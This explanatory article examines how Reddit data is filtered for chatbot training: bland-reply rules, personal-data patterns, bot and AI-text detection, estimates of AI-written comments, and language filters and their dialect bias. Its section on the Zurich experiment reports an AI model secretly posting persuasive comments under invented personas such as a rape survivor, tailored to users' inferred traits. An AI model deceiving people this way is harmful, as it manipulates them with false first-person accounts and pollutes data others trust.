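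Zhang and colleagues tried to remove bland replies from the training data. They split each reply into overlapping three-word sequences and removed it if 90% of those sequences occurred more than 1,000 times in the data. "I have no idea what you are talking about" has seven sequences, all surely common, so it is removed. "I have no idea what a capybara eats" has six, but two contain "capybara", so at most four (67%) are common and the reply stays.

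A single unusual word protects a reply very well, because a word in the middle belongs to three sequences. If every other sequence is common, the common share is

$$\frac{(n-2)-3}{n-2} = \frac{n-5}{n-2}$$

which only reaches 90% at *n* = 32. In any shorter reply, one rare word away from the ends is enough. This helps explain why the test removed only about 1% of the data, though Zhang and colleagues call it aggressive.

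DialoGPT's filter for bland replies can't assess replies of one or two words, which are often the blandest. Another of its tests requires a reply to contain at least one of the 50 most common English words, as a sign that the text is English. "Thanks!" probably fails that test, but "I agree." passes because it contains "I".

The replies that the test for common word sequences wrongly drops are mostly kind ones. "I am so sorry for your loss" consists entirely of such sequences, but it is what most people would say to someone whose father has just died. The test checks only the reply, so it drops standard phrases even when they are appropriate.

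Filtering didn't solve the problem of stock replies. Zhang and colleagues also had DialoGPT write 16 candidate replies, then used a second model to pick the reply that best predicted the previous message. "I don't know" scores badly because it could follow almost anything. Meena's list has no test of this kind, although its limit of 100 repeats removes the most common stock replies. Its builders instead had the model generate 20 replies at random and took the most probable. In their examples, this gave more varied answers than beam search, the usual way of looking for a very probable sentence. When asked why it liked the ocean, the model using beam search mostly repeated, with small variations, that it didn't like the ocean but loved it.

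### Personal data

Of the seven lists, only Dolma's has an explicit rule on personal data. Soldaini and colleagues search for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses with regular expressions, which describe the pattern a string must match. Tools that use a language model would find more personal information, but were too slow for a collection of this size.

On web pages with up to five matches for personal information, Dolma's developers replaced each match with a marker and kept the rest of the text. On Reddit, they dropped the whole comment or submission for a single match because so many of the texts are short. Some matches identify nobody. Many home routers use the address 192.168.1.1, and some software version numbers look like IP addresses. Unless the patterns make exceptions for these, the rule will drop comments that contain them, including advice on fixing a network.

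It also misses most of the details that make a Reddit post personal. A colleague could easily recognise a user who mentions her age, town, employer and divorce, even if her comment contains no email address or phone number for a pattern to match. PLATO-2's ban on `u/` gives a little accidental protection because it removes comments that mention other users in the usual format.

### Has anyone tested the rules?

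The proper test of a rule is an ablation, which compares two models trained identically except that the rule was applied to only one model's data. This is expensive, and there is hardly any such evidence for text rules on Reddit. Adiwardana and colleagues filtered their data "to improve the generation quality", and Bao and colleagues give almost the same reason. Roller and colleagues wanted "a cleaner training signal". None of them reports an experiment on a single rule. Three papers used the 70% threshold for letters within about two years, and none reports trying 60% or 80%.

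Two BlenderBot models were trained on differently filtered versions of the Reddit data, though not to test the effect of filtering. The smallest model, with 90 million parameters, was trained on the less filtered version and had a perplexity of 25.6 on Reddit, against 13.3 for the model with 2.7 billion parameters. But the models also differ in size and vocabulary, and Roller and colleagues warn that their perplexities aren't comparable.

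Soldaini and colleagues ran ablations for Dolma, training models of 1.2 billion parameters on up to 150 billion tokens. For the Reddit data, they tested only whether to keep comments separate or join them into threads, not the 500-character cutoff.

The developers did test filters on web pages. One rule from C4, an earlier collection of cleaned web text, removes paragraphs that don't end in punctuation. Using that rule alone produced better models than using the full set of C4 rules, so adding plausible rules can make a model worse. Replacing detected personal data or removing the pages that contained it made no difference to performance, as expected for a rule that affects about 0.02% of pages. The rule is still useful because it is meant to protect people. But the performance result can't be carried over to Reddit, where the developers remove the whole text and the share affected may be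 different.

The filters on web pages also overlapped very little in what they removed, so their losses added up. If the same is true on Reddit, a long list of rules removes far more comments than any single rule. Ten independent rules that each drop 5% of comments would together drop 40%. If removing a comment also removes the replies beneath it, only about 3% of the comments at level seven of a thread would survive.

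The usual tests would not reveal the harm done by removing short comments. Roller and colleagues set aside a small part of their filtered data to test BlenderBot's predictions. A model can do very well on such a test without ever having seen "Yes.", because the filter has removed it from the test data too. Dolma's main tests are mostly multiple-choice questions on science and common sense, so scores would hardly change if thanks, condolences and one-word answers were missing from the training data. To detect the harm, people would have to talk to two chatbots that differ only in whether the rule was applied to their training data.

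## How are bots recognised, and does it work on comments written by AI?

Most bots in the older dumps are simple scripts that aren't disguised as people. Researchers find them by their usernames, by stock phrases such as "I am a bot", or by how often and how repetitively they post. These methods hardly work on text from a language model, which reads much like human writing and often appears under an ordinary username. Statistical detectors work better, but they need fairly long comments and are less reliable on text from newer models.

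### What scripted bots post

The most familiar bot is AutoModerator, a tool that Reddit gives to every subreddit's moderators. It removes posts according to rules they set and writes notices that explain a removal or remind people how to behave. RemindMeBot confirms that it will remind a user about a thread on a chosen date. A bot called autotldr summarises linked news articles. Another, haikusbot, finds comments that happen to have a haiku's syllable count and sets them out in three lines.

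Bot comments are bad training text for a chatbot, even if readers like them. Suppose AutoModerator posts the same notice under every submission in a subreddit, and each submission also gets nine direct replies from people. One in ten direct replies is then this notice. As with the placeholder `[deleted]`, a model would learn to treat the notice as the most probable single reply to any submission, whatever its topic. Models also tend to memorise text that appears thousands of times in their training data.

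Removing only the bot's comment leaves its replies behind. Many just say "good bot" or "bad bot", which makes no sense without the comment above. BlenderBot's filtering removes the comment and every reply beneath it.

### Lists, usernames and stock phrases

The teams behind BlenderBot and PLATO-2 dropped comments by known bots. A list of known bots rarely includes people if someone has checked it, but it omits any bot that nobody noticed. Singer, Ferrara and colleagues (2016), in *Evidence of Online Performance Deterioration in User Sessions on Reddit*, used an unofficial list from the subreddit of autowikibot, a bot that posted extracts from Wikipedia. That list would have missed any bot that started after its last update.

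Adiwardana and colleagues instead dropped every message whose author had "bot" in their username when they built Meena. This rule needs no upkeep and finds new bots, but it misses AutoModerator and also removes messages from people whose usernames contain "botanist", "bottle", "both" or "Talbot".

A third method searches the text of the comment for phrases that bots use. Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2025), in *Incivility in Public Health Policy Discussions Spills Over to Public Engagement*, studied Reddit comments that mention climate change. They removed any that contained one of eight phrases, as well as everything by an account that posts summaries of subreddits. Two of the phrases, "I am a bot" and "This action was performed automatically", match AutoModerator's usual notice, and another is haikusbot's sign-off.

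People use some of these phrases too. A person could easily write "This book has been suggested", which is on the list, or ask "Do you think I am a bot?", which contains "I am a bot". The filter also misses some bots that print their signature in small raised letters. Reddit's markup for this puts a caret before each word, so the dump contains `^I ^am ^a ^bot`, which a plain search for the phrase won't find.

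### Repetition and unusual activity

To study whether people's comments get worse the longer they keep posting, Singer and colleagues took 55 million comments from April 2015 and removed every user who had posted exactly the same comment more than 100 times. Unlike Meena's limit on repeats, this limit applies to each account separately, so a common comment like "Thanks!" gets a user removed only if that user posted it more than 100 times. The rule should catch AutoModerator, but not RemindMeBot or autotldr, whose comments contain a new date or a new summary each time.

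They also dropped sessions of more than ten comments, partly to remove more bots. A session is a run of comments by one user with no gap of more than an hour. Dropping the long sessions removed about 7.25 million comments, or 13% of the total. The repetition rule, the bot list and the exclusion of deleted accounts had together removed only 4.5 million.

Many of those 7.25 million comments probably came from people. Someone who comments every ten minutes during a two-hour football match writes a dozen comments. Singer and colleagues also found that longer sessions began with longer and higher-scoring comments, so the rule may remove some of the better writing. Their main results were the same with the long sessions included, but a dialogue dataset that applied the rule would lose some of its most talkative contributors.

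Here is how the four automatic rules treat five kinds of account:

| Account | "bot" in the username | "I am a bot" or "I'm a bot" | Same comment over 100 times | Very high activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoModerator | missed | caught | caught | caught |
| RemindMeBot | caught | missed | missed | caught |
| autotldr | missed | caught | missed | caught |
| A person called "botanist" | wrongly caught | left alone | left alone | left alone, unless very talkative |
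| A regular in r/counting | left alone | left alone | left alone | caught |

Using all the rules together catches all three bots, but it also removes both people.

It's hard to say how often these rules go wrong, because none of the teams that used them reports how many people the rules removed or how many bots they missed. Trained classifiers do have published test results. Ng and Carley (2023) built one called *BotBuster*, which combines separate models for different parts of an account's information, such as its username and its posts. On a Reddit dataset, it had an F1 score of about 60%. F1 combines the share of bots that a classifier finds with the share of the accounts it flags that are bots, so a classifier with 60% on both would score 60%. That is probably too low for deciding which accounts to delete, at least without a person checking.

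Scripted bots may not account for many comments anyway. In the r/antiwork study from earlier, bots and deletion placeholders together made up 3.9%.

### People who post like bots

Members of the subreddit r/counting have spent years replying to each other with the next number, such as 3,141,593 after 3,141,592. Humans write these replies, but a model can learn nothing about conversation from them.

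Graham and Carlon (2026), in *On the Internet no-one knows you’re not a bot*, argue that repetitive posting doesn't prove automation, since people do it by hand for many reasons. They call all of it "botting", whether it is done by a person, a program or both. This definition is useful for training data because a string of numbers is useless for training whether a person or a program posted it.

Most bot rules miss the comments on r/counting, where people take turns posting the next number. Its members have ordinary usernames and don't sign their comments as bots, and each comment is a new number, so duplicate filters don't catch it. A limit on activity would catch the most active members, but it would also delete whatever they had written elsewhere on Reddit.

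The text rules from the previous section work better. A comment made only of digits fails Meena's test for 70% letters and DialoGPT's test for common English words. BlenderBot had neither test, and a number such as "3,141,592" would pass its five-character minimum. But BlenderBot excluded comments deeper than level seven, so it would have kept at most seven numbers from each chain of counters' replies, which often contains about a thousand comments.

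The simplest solution is to blocklist the whole subreddit. This also removes the chat that some members add after their number, but that is a small loss.

### SolidGoldMagikarp

Usernames from r/counting later turned up in OpenAI's models. In February 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins described on the forum LessWrong a set of strings that GPT-3 models could not repeat. When asked to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", a model could answer "distribute". Other strings produced evasions or insults. Several of the strings in the set, including SolidGoldMagikarp and TheNitromeFan, were the usernames of prolific r/counting posters.

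GPT-2 and GPT-3 use a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which OpenAI built with byte pair encoding. This method starts with single bytes, joins the pair that most often occurs side by side in a sample of text into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full. A 17-letter username becomes a single token only if it is very common in the sample.

The model then learns a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding, from the contexts in which the token occurs. If the training text hardly ever contains SolidGoldMagikarp, training barely adjusts that token's embedding. A prompt containing the name then gives the model an input it was not prepared for, and the output is unpredictable.

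This much is well supported. Anyone can look up the names in the published vocabulary, and *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) found poorly trained tokens in many other models. But OpenAI has not released the text used to build the vocabulary, so nobody outside the company can confirm how the names got there. The usual guess is that this text included r/counting and the text used to train the model mostly didn't.

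The counters wrote numbers, so the names can't have come only from what they wrote. The sample must have included pages or records that showed the names, perhaps beside each comment or in a table of top counters.

Whatever the exact route, developers should clean the data before building the vocabulary as well as before training. The vocabulary OpenAI introduced with newer models such as GPT-4 splits SolidGoldMagikarp into several ordinary pieces.

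### Why the old rules miss AI-written comments

Someone who pastes a ChatGPT answer into Reddit posts it under their usual username, without a signature. The wording is new each time, and they may do this only twice a week. None of the bot rules described so far would remove such a comment.

La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, looked for machine-written comments in 51 large subreddits from 2022 to 2024 and found them concentrated among about 2% of active users. Detected comments made up only about 10% to 40% of what these users posted, so blocking their accounts would mostly delete their own writing.

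Requiring a minimum score doesn't help much either. La Cava and colleagues compared the scores of machine and human comments in 102 cases, each covering one subreddit in one month. The scores differed consistently in 26 cases, and machine comments scored higher in 25 of those. The study didn't match comments by topic or by the author's popularity, so it doesn't prove that readers prefer AI comments, but it does suggest that voters aren't filtering them out.

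The length rules may matter more than any of the bot rules. Machine comments were longer than human ones in every type of subreddit, for example 335 words against 264 in information-seeking subreddits. BlenderBot's 128-token limit would exclude a typical multi-paragraph chatbot answer by accident, while Dolma's 500-character minimum would favour it.

### How a detector scores a comment

La Cava and colleagues used Fast-DetectGPT, which measures how predictable a text is to a small language model. At each position, the small model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The score compares the log-probability of the tokens that actually came with what the model would expect on average:

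$$d = \frac{\sum_t \log p(x_t) - \sum_t \mathrm{E}_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t \mathrm{Var}_t}}$$

Here E and Var are the mean and variance of the log-probability at each position, taken over the tokens the model might have chosen. Suppose a text has one position and two possible words, with probabilities of 90% and 10%. The likely word scores about +0.3 and the unlikely one −3. People choose unlikely words more often than language models do, so a high total suggests that a machine wrote the text.

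A single position in a text provides very little evidence, so the method needs a fairly long text. La Cava and colleagues tested only comments of at least 250 tokens, which left 9 million of their 38 million comments. Another study set the minimum at 200 characters, which still excluded 73% of comments in its hobby subreddits. A dataset with BlenderBot's length limit contains no comments that meet the 250-token minimum.

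### How much of Reddit is AI-written?

Three studies give estimates, and they measure different things:

| Study | Text tested | Detector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, 2024 | 982,440 comments, January 2022 to July 2024 | a classifier trained on text from 12 models | flagged share rose from 1.31% to 2.45% |
| La Cava and colleagues, 2025 | 9.0 million long comments from 51 subreddits, 2022 to 2024 | Fast-DetectGPT with a strict threshold | monthly peaks of up to 8.46% in one subreddit |
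| Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026 | 274,411 posts and 223,775 comments, 2021–22 and 2024–25 | average detector scores, with no individual verdicts | AI posts rose 2 to 3 points more in advice subreddits than in hobby ones; comments showed no such rise |

The 2.45% comes from Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*. Many of the comments behind it must be human, because their detector wrongly flagged 1.70% of Reddit comments that people had written. If it flags a share *f* of human comments and a share *d* of AI ones, the true AI share is

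$$\text{AI share} = \frac{\text{flagged share} - f}{d - f}$$

Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the detector flagged about 1.3% of Reddit comments, presumably almost all by mistake. Its benchmark results suggest that it catches 98% of AI comments. If so, and if its false-positive rate *f* is 1.3%, AI wrote about 1.2% of comments in July 2024. If *f* is 1.70%, the share was 0.8%. In both cases, people wrote most of the comments it flagged. If the detector catches only half of AI comments in real use, the first estimate doubles to 2.4%.

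The flagged share reached 37% on Medium, a blogging site, and peaked at 39% on Quora, a question-and-answer site. Sun and colleagues conclude that Reddit's users rely on language models much less. That seems right, since the same detector had similar error rates on all three sites.

La Cava and colleagues found large differences between subreddits. The share peaked at 8.46% in r/teenagers, 7.69% in r/malefashionadvice and 6.33% in r/askscience, but at 1.28% in r/politics. It was minimal in r/SuicideWatch and r/mentalhealth.

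The r/teenagers figure is doubtful. The detector was already flagging text there as machine-written before ChatGPT existed, and the researchers found that this text was repetitive and had no punctuation. They suggest that it came from earlier, cruder software. But repetitive text is easy to predict whoever writes it, so some of it could be teenagers pasting the same line over and over.

The peaks also make AI text look more common than it was. Discussion subreddits supplied 1.45 million of the 9 million tested comments and 20.83% of those flagged by the detector. None of these subreddits had more than 1.28% of its comments flagged in any month, so together they had at most about 18,600 flagged comments. The total across all subreddits was therefore no more than about 89,000, or 1% of the tested comments. However, the threshold was deliberately strict, and loosening it from 0.99 to 0.95 doubled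 the estimate.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, used average detector scores instead of thresholds. They tested whether scores changed more between 2021–22 and 2024–25 in advice subreddits such as r/legaladvice and r/techsupport than in hobby ones such as r/knitting. This comparison cancels out a detector's constant bias against some writers, but it also cancels out any increase in AI text that affected both groups equally, so it can't measure the total share of AI text. Average scores for posts fell in both groups, and the advice subreddits showed a relative increase only because scores in the hobby ones fell further.

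They also tested the detectors on Reddit text. They had four language models write posts and comments to match real ones, then measured how often a detector scored a random AI text above a random human one. Guessing gives 50%. Fast-DetectGPT reached 88% to 97% on posts. On comments, it reached 79% for GPT-4o but only 55% to 66% for the other three models. A second detector, Binoculars, did better, with 94% for GPT-4o and 85% for Claude Sonnet 4, but it fell to 70% for GLM-5.2, the only one of the four models from 2026.

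This weakens the reassuring result for comments and suggests that La Cava and colleagues missed some too, although their longer comments should have been easier to judge. A share of about 1% to 2% for 2024 fits the published figures, but nobody has a good estimate for 2026, and the true share could be much higher.

### Who gets wrongly flagged?

Deleting every flagged comment would also affect some writers more than others. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) ran an older OpenAI detector on 59,947 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5% of posts from Reddit in general. Some of the flagged posts may have come from a language model, so the difference may not be entirely error. Ibrahim and Zaki note that other research has found detectors to be biased against people who write English as a second language.

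An OpenAI detector from the same family was right only 61.5% of the time in Sun and colleagues' benchmark, probably because OpenAI had trained it to recognise GPT-2. Using it to clean Reddit would remove some comments written by people and leave most modern AI text in place.

### The Zurich experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted about 1,800 AI-written comments in r/changemyview. Members post an opinion there, invite others to argue them out of it, and award a "delta" to anyone who succeeds. The subreddit's rules forbid undisclosed AI comments. Its moderators learned about the experiment only after it had ended, and they told members in late April.

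Some comments were written as if by a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. Under the prompt, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the model was not allowed to lie about facts but was allowed to "make up a persona and share details about your past experiences". For some comments, the researchers first used another model to guess the target's age, gender, politics and other traits from their earlier posts. A university spokeswoman confirmed to The Washington Post (2025) that an ethics committee had reviewed the wider project, which included four studies. After the protests, the researchers decided not to publish their results.

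A draft had put the AI's success rate at three to six times that of human commenters. Willison doubted that this was a fair comparison of models with people, because the model could invent a suitable life story for each argument. (Human users can do that too, of course, but presumably most don't.)

The experiment shows that the old rules can do little to detect AI-written comments. It produced about 15 comments a day across several accounts, each written for a specific conversation and often persuasive enough to earn a delta. An archive that copied the comments soon after they were posted contains their text without any label marking it as AI-written. A model trained on that archive learns from detailed first-person accounts of events that never happened.

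### What Reddit does about it

Individual subreddits were the first to act. *AI Rules?* (Lloyd, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) examined the rules of more than 300,000 subreddits and found that the number with a rule on AI had more than doubled in a year. Such rules were still uncommon. They appeared most often in large subreddits and those about art or celebrities, and many dealt with images rather than text.

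Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced the company's own measures on bots in a post on 25 March 2026. PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality here's how the platform fights back* (2026) lists a label for permitted bots, continued removal of spam, and human verification for selected accounts. The label reads "[App]" and has appeared on account profiles since 31 March, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). If future archives record the label, researchers will have a field that identifies some automated accounts.

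Verification applies only to accounts that already look suspicious, such as those that post unusually fast. Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non human accounts weighs personhood verification methods* reports that Reddit said verification would be rare. The company prefers passkeys, which let people confirm a login with their phone or computer. It may also use outside services that check biometrics or, as a last resort, identity documents.

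A passkey can show that a person is behind an account, but not that the person wrote the comments. Anyone who pastes in chatbot text can pass the check, and using AI to write a post doesn't break Reddit's sitewide rules. The measures target fake accounts rather than AI text, so they can't keep AI text out of new dumps.

Reddit also uses language models to look for coordinated fake behaviour. In July 2026 it said its systems had caught 25,000 spammy posts and comments a day in the first quarter, according to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026). Reddit attributed the growth in detected spam to better tools rather than a meaningful increase in spam. It also reported blocking 23 million views of spam a day and cancelling nearly two million votes from fake accounts. PPC Land's *Reddit at 21 Huffman reveals 23 million spam views blocked daily* explains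 these figures.

Users' exposure to spam fell by 20%, but reports disagree about the baseline. The Star compares it with the same period a year earlier, while Chen (2026), in *Reddit To Combat AI With More AI*, compares it with the previous three months. None of the figures measures how much spam got through. For scale, 25,000 is about 0.5% of the five million comments users added each day in 2019.

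People who plant posts on Reddit have a strong incentive to get past filters, because chatbots quote the site. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026), an opinion piece, found upvotes on sale for two cents each and estimated that 40 cents' worth would lift a planted post into the score range that chatbots tend to quote. Because upvotes are so cheap, requiring a minimum score does very little to keep planted posts out of a training set.

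### Would it be safer to use only old dumps?

Since detectors are unreliable, an alternative is to use only comments from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. BlenderBot's data ends in July 2019, well before that date, but Dolma's runs to March 2023 and so includes the first surge in AI comments. In February 2023, Sun and colleagues' detector flagged 2.93% of Reddit comments as AI-written, close to the highest figure in their study.

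A date cut-off removes nearly all modern AI text without requiring a judgement about whether any individual writer used AI. AutoModerator comments and r/counting threads from before the cut-off remain, so the older rules are still necessary.

At the 2019 rate of five million comments a day, a cut-off in November 2022 discards over seven billion comments by December 2026, more than Pushshift's whole archive held in April 2019. If 1% of them came from AI, the cut-off would remove 99 human comments for every AI comment. The model would also learn nothing from Reddit about the news, products, software and slang of those four years.

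The case for a cut-off is stronger if the AI share has risen a lot since 2024, as it has on the web as a whole. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that 24% of web pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share has been rising almost twice as fast since January 2025 as in the two years before. Reddit has had much less AI text than other sites in the past, so the 24% estimate can't be assumed to apply there.

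Whether to include Reddit threads from after 2022 depends on what the model is for. A chatbot that needs Reddit only for conversational style loses little without them, because people in 2019 argued, joked and consoled each other much as they do now. A model that has to answer questions about current software or prices needs newer threads. Its developers could take these from selected subreddits and check samples by hand, but a low detector score would no longer be much evidence that a person wrote them.

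## How is non-English text removed, and what is lost with it?

Nearly all the Reddit datasets described so far are English by design, but Pushshift's records don't give a comment's language. Developers have to infer it from the subreddit, the comment's first character, a list of common words, or a program trained to recognise languages. Each method lets through some non-English text and discards some English. The trained programs do worst on short comments and dialect.

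### Four filters

Roller and colleagues used two rules to remove non-English text from BlenderBot's training data. They dropped everything from known non-English subreddits and any comment that started with a non-ASCII character. ASCII is a set of 128 characters that includes unaccented Latin letters, digits and basic punctuation.

The ASCII rule removes most comments in Russian, Arabic, Greek or Japanese, because they normally begin with a letter from their own script. It removes few comments in Spanish, French or German, where most words start with a plain Latin letter. For example, it removes a Spanish question that opens with "¿" but keeps the comment "Gracias".

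The test Zhang and colleagues used for DialoGPT, which checks for one of the 50 most common English words, also lets some foreign text through. The list includes "a", which is also an everyday word in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, and surely "in", which is also an everyday word in German and Dutch. "Ich wohne in Berlin" would pass. Longer foreign comments are more likely to contain one of these words.

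Dolma's developers used a classifier that gives each language a probability, and dropped any document that scored below 0.5 for English. According to *FineWeb2* (2025), the classifier was the 176-language version of fastText. More elaborate classifiers are too slow and expensive for collections of this size.

*OpenLID-v3* (2026) describes how fastText works. It has a learned list of numbers for each word and for each short run of letters, and it adds these lists together to get a total, *h*. It then compares *h* with the learned weights *w* of every language:

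$$p(\text{language } k \mid \text{text}) = \frac{e^{w_k \cdot h}}{\sum_j e^{w_j \cdot h}}$$

A few odd spellings hardly matter in a comment of several paragraphs, because hundreds of pieces contribute to *h*, but a single one can determine the result for a two-word reply.

### How a subreddit gets onto the list

Roller and colleagues don't explain how they identified non-English subreddits. For their study of removed comments, Chandrasekharan and Gilbert ran langdetect, a free language classifier, on each subreddit's comments and discarded the subreddits that weren't mainly in English.

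Taking the majority makes up for a poor classifier. Suppose it mislabels each English comment with probability *e*, independently of the others. The chance that it gets most of *n* comments wrong is

$$\sum_{k > n/2} \binom{n}{k} e^k (1-e)^{n-k}$$

If *e* is 30%, which is realistic for very short messages, the chance is about 8% for 11 comments and 0.001% for 101. Real errors aren't independent, so a subreddit whose members share the same slang could still end up on the list.

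The bigger weakness is that the list keeps or removes each subreddit as a whole. *CodeSwitch-Reddit* (2019), a study of posts that mix languages, observes that country subreddits such as r/greece and r/philippines often contain both English and the local language. If 55% of a subreddit's comments are in Tagalog, the list also discards the other 45%. If only 45% are in Tagalog, it keeps them along with the rest.

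A subreddit list also can't touch foreign comments in English forums. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *MDIA*, looked at 200 million comments from January 2020 and found that many in less common languages were in big general subreddits such as r/AskReddit and r/funny. (Some of these may have been English comments that the classifier got wrong, since those would also pile up in the biggest English subreddits.)

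### Hard cases

Here is what each filter would do with five awkward comments, if r/de, the largest German-language subreddit, is on the list:

| Comment | Subreddit list | First character | 50 common words | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Muchas gracias por la ayuda", in an English subreddit | keeps | keeps | drops | probably drops |
| "I tried it pero no funciona", in an English subreddit | keeps | keeps | keeps | could do either |
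| An English sentence that opens with an emoji or a curly quotation mark | keeps | drops | keeps | probably keeps |
| "Nice work" | keeps | keeps | drops | could do either |
| An English sentence in r/de | drops | keeps | keeps | probably keeps |

BlenderBot's two rules together still let in the Spanish thanks and the mixed sentence, and they also remove some good English. Many phones turn straight quotation marks into curly ones, so a comment that opens with a quotation can fail because of the device its author used. "£20 is too much" also fails. Because a failed comment's replies are removed with it, an entire English discussion can disappear if its top comment begins with a smiley emoji.

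Emoji can confuse classifiers too. Zhang, Shen and colleagues found so many errors with the classifier langid.py that they added langdetect and required both to agree. Their Japanese data still contained the sports chant "CINCY TAKE MY ENERGY", apparently because the emoticon before it used a Japanese character for its arms.

Language classifiers usually identify only one of the languages in a mixed sentence. *DIVERS-Bench* (Ojo, Kamel and Adelani, 2025) tested several classifiers on sentences that switch language partway through. The best result was for Basque and Spanish, where one classifier identified both languages in 16% of sentences. For English and Hindi, no classifier did so in as many as 1%. The classifiers tended to choose dominant languages such as English, so an English filter probably keeps a good deal of mixed text.

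### Short messages and dialect

The best-known evidence of bias in these tools comes from Twitter. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, matched the locations of US tweets with census data and trained a model to learn which words were typical of which neighbourhoods. They then used it to identify tweets whose wording was strongly associated with Black or with white Americans. These labels describe the wording, so the writer may belong to either group.

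langid.py classified 13.2% of the Black-aligned tweets as non-English, against 7.6% of the white-aligned ones. Twitter's own classifier had a similar gap, at 8.4% against 5.9%. The researchers read 300 of the tweets that these tools had rejected, and only three were clearly in another language.

Blodgett and O'Connor (2017), in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, then checked whether the gap existed only because the Black-aligned tweets were shorter. They compared tweets of similar length, using 2,500 from each group in each length band. In the table, the first figure is the share of Black-aligned tweets that the classifier recognised as English, and the second is the share of white-aligned ones:

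| Classifier | Up to 5 words | 6 to 10 words | Over 15 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| langid.py | 68.0% / 70.8% | 84.6% / 91.6% | 96.2% / 99.8% |
| IBM Watson | 62.8% / 77.9% | 91.9% / 95.7% | 98.0% / 99.6% |
| Microsoft Azure | 87.6% / 94.2% | 98.5% / 99.6% | 99.5% / 99.9% |
| Twitter | 54.0% / 73.7% | 87.5% / 91.5% | 98.5% / 95.1% |

Tweet length matters more than dialect here, but dialect still makes a difference at almost every length, most of all in the shortest tweets. 41.7% of the Black-aligned tweets had five words or fewer.

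A stricter threshold wouldn't necessarily help, because a classifier can be both wrong and certain. langid.py was more than 99.9% confident that "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!" was Danish. ("Den" is "then", and "finna" means "about to".)

The 2016 study also proposed a fix. When langid.py classified a message as non-English, the researchers still counted it as English if their own model strongly linked its wording to Black, white or Hispanic Americans. This raised the share of strongly Black-aligned messages recognised as English from 80.1% to 99.5%. Training a similar model on Reddit would be hard, because its comments don't come with a location.

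DialoGPT uses a word list instead of a classifier, but the list may also discriminate by dialect. "I don't know" passes because it contains "I", but the spelling "iont know" probably fails. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor found that this spelling is strongly associated with Black Americans.

### Are newer classifiers any better?

Language classifiers still do much worse on informal text. Ojo and colleagues compared eight classifiers on professionally translated sentences and on tweets, counting only the languages each one supports. All eight scored lower on tweets. The F1 score fell from 93.3 to 71.1 for fastText's 176-language model and from 95.7 to 71.8 for GlotLID, a newer model that covers about 2,000 languages. These scores are averages over several languages, so they don't show how much English text a filter would wrongly remove.

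*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality on web pages. Thirteen, including the language filters, gave lower average scores to pages in African American Language than to pages in mainstream white English. A lower average does not necessarily mean more deletions, because a filter removes only pages that score below its threshold. The study's reliance on the 2016 Twitter model to find the dialect pages also weakens the evidence. When native speakers checked pages from another web collection that this model had scored at 0.8 or higher, they found features of the dialect in fewer than a third.

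Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026), in *CommonLID*, also report that classifiers do worse on English social media and non-standard English, but they cite the 2017 Twitter study for this. For their own test set of web text in 109 languages, they discarded lines of fewer than 10 characters because identifying the language of such short text wasn't a meaningful task. That is a useful lower limit for filtering Reddit comments by language, and it would exclude a nine-character comment such as "Nice work".

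They couldn't use langid.py to clean Nigerian Pidgin, Irish or Scottish Gaelic because it made the opposite error, too often mistaking those languages for English.

None of these studies measures how much English a filter removes from Reddit. The Twitter results suggest that Dolma loses little, because its comments have at least 500 characters, or roughly 90 words. The same classifier would remove far more of the English in a collection of short replies like BlenderBot's.

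### How much of Reddit isn't in English?

Zhang, Shen and colleagues downloaded all 3 billion Reddit comments from 2020 and found that about 5% were not in English. That is around 150 million comments, slightly more than the number of dialogues in DialoGPT's training set. Five languages accounted for over half of the non-English comments. Chinese, Japanese and Arabic were rare for languages with so many speakers.

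*PANDORA Talks* (2020) presents a Reddit dataset for studying personality. A fastText classifier labelled 16.6 million of its comments as English, 87,309 as Spanish and 72,651 as French. English made up 97.6% of the comments in the ten most common languages. The dataset doesn't represent Reddit as a whole, and some of the labels look doubtful. For example, Esperanto came eighth with 19,501 comments, ahead of Swedish and Polish. Reddit does have Esperanto speakers, but many of those comments were probably mislabelled.

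Since so much of Reddit is in English, even a small error rate has a large effect on what a filter throws away. If a classifier catches every foreign comment but also rejects a share *e* of the English ones, the English share of its rejects is

$$\frac{0.95e}{0.95e + 0.05}$$

If langid.py misclassified English comments as often as it does white-aligned tweets (7.6%), 59% of the comments it rejected would be English. At its 0.2% error rate on the longest of those tweets, 4% would be. The same errors inflate estimates of the share of non-English text, so the true share for 2020 may be below 5%.

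### Machine translation

The non-English share may have grown since then. In May 2024, Reddit was testing automatic translation of the whole site into French (LocReport, *Reddit tests automatic, whole-site translation into French using LLM-based AI*, 2024). By the third quarter of 2025, it offered translation in 30 languages and called it a major driver of growth outside the US (AllMind, *RDDT Q3 2025 Earnings Call*, 2025). A quarter later, it offered translation in 35 languages (PPC Land, *Reddit hits 726m revenue as AI powered ads drive 70 growth*).

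By 2025, more than half of Reddit's daily users were outside the US (64.4 million, against 51.6 million inside it; The Desk, 2025). But many of them write in English, and there seems to be no published count of Reddit's languages for any year after 2020.

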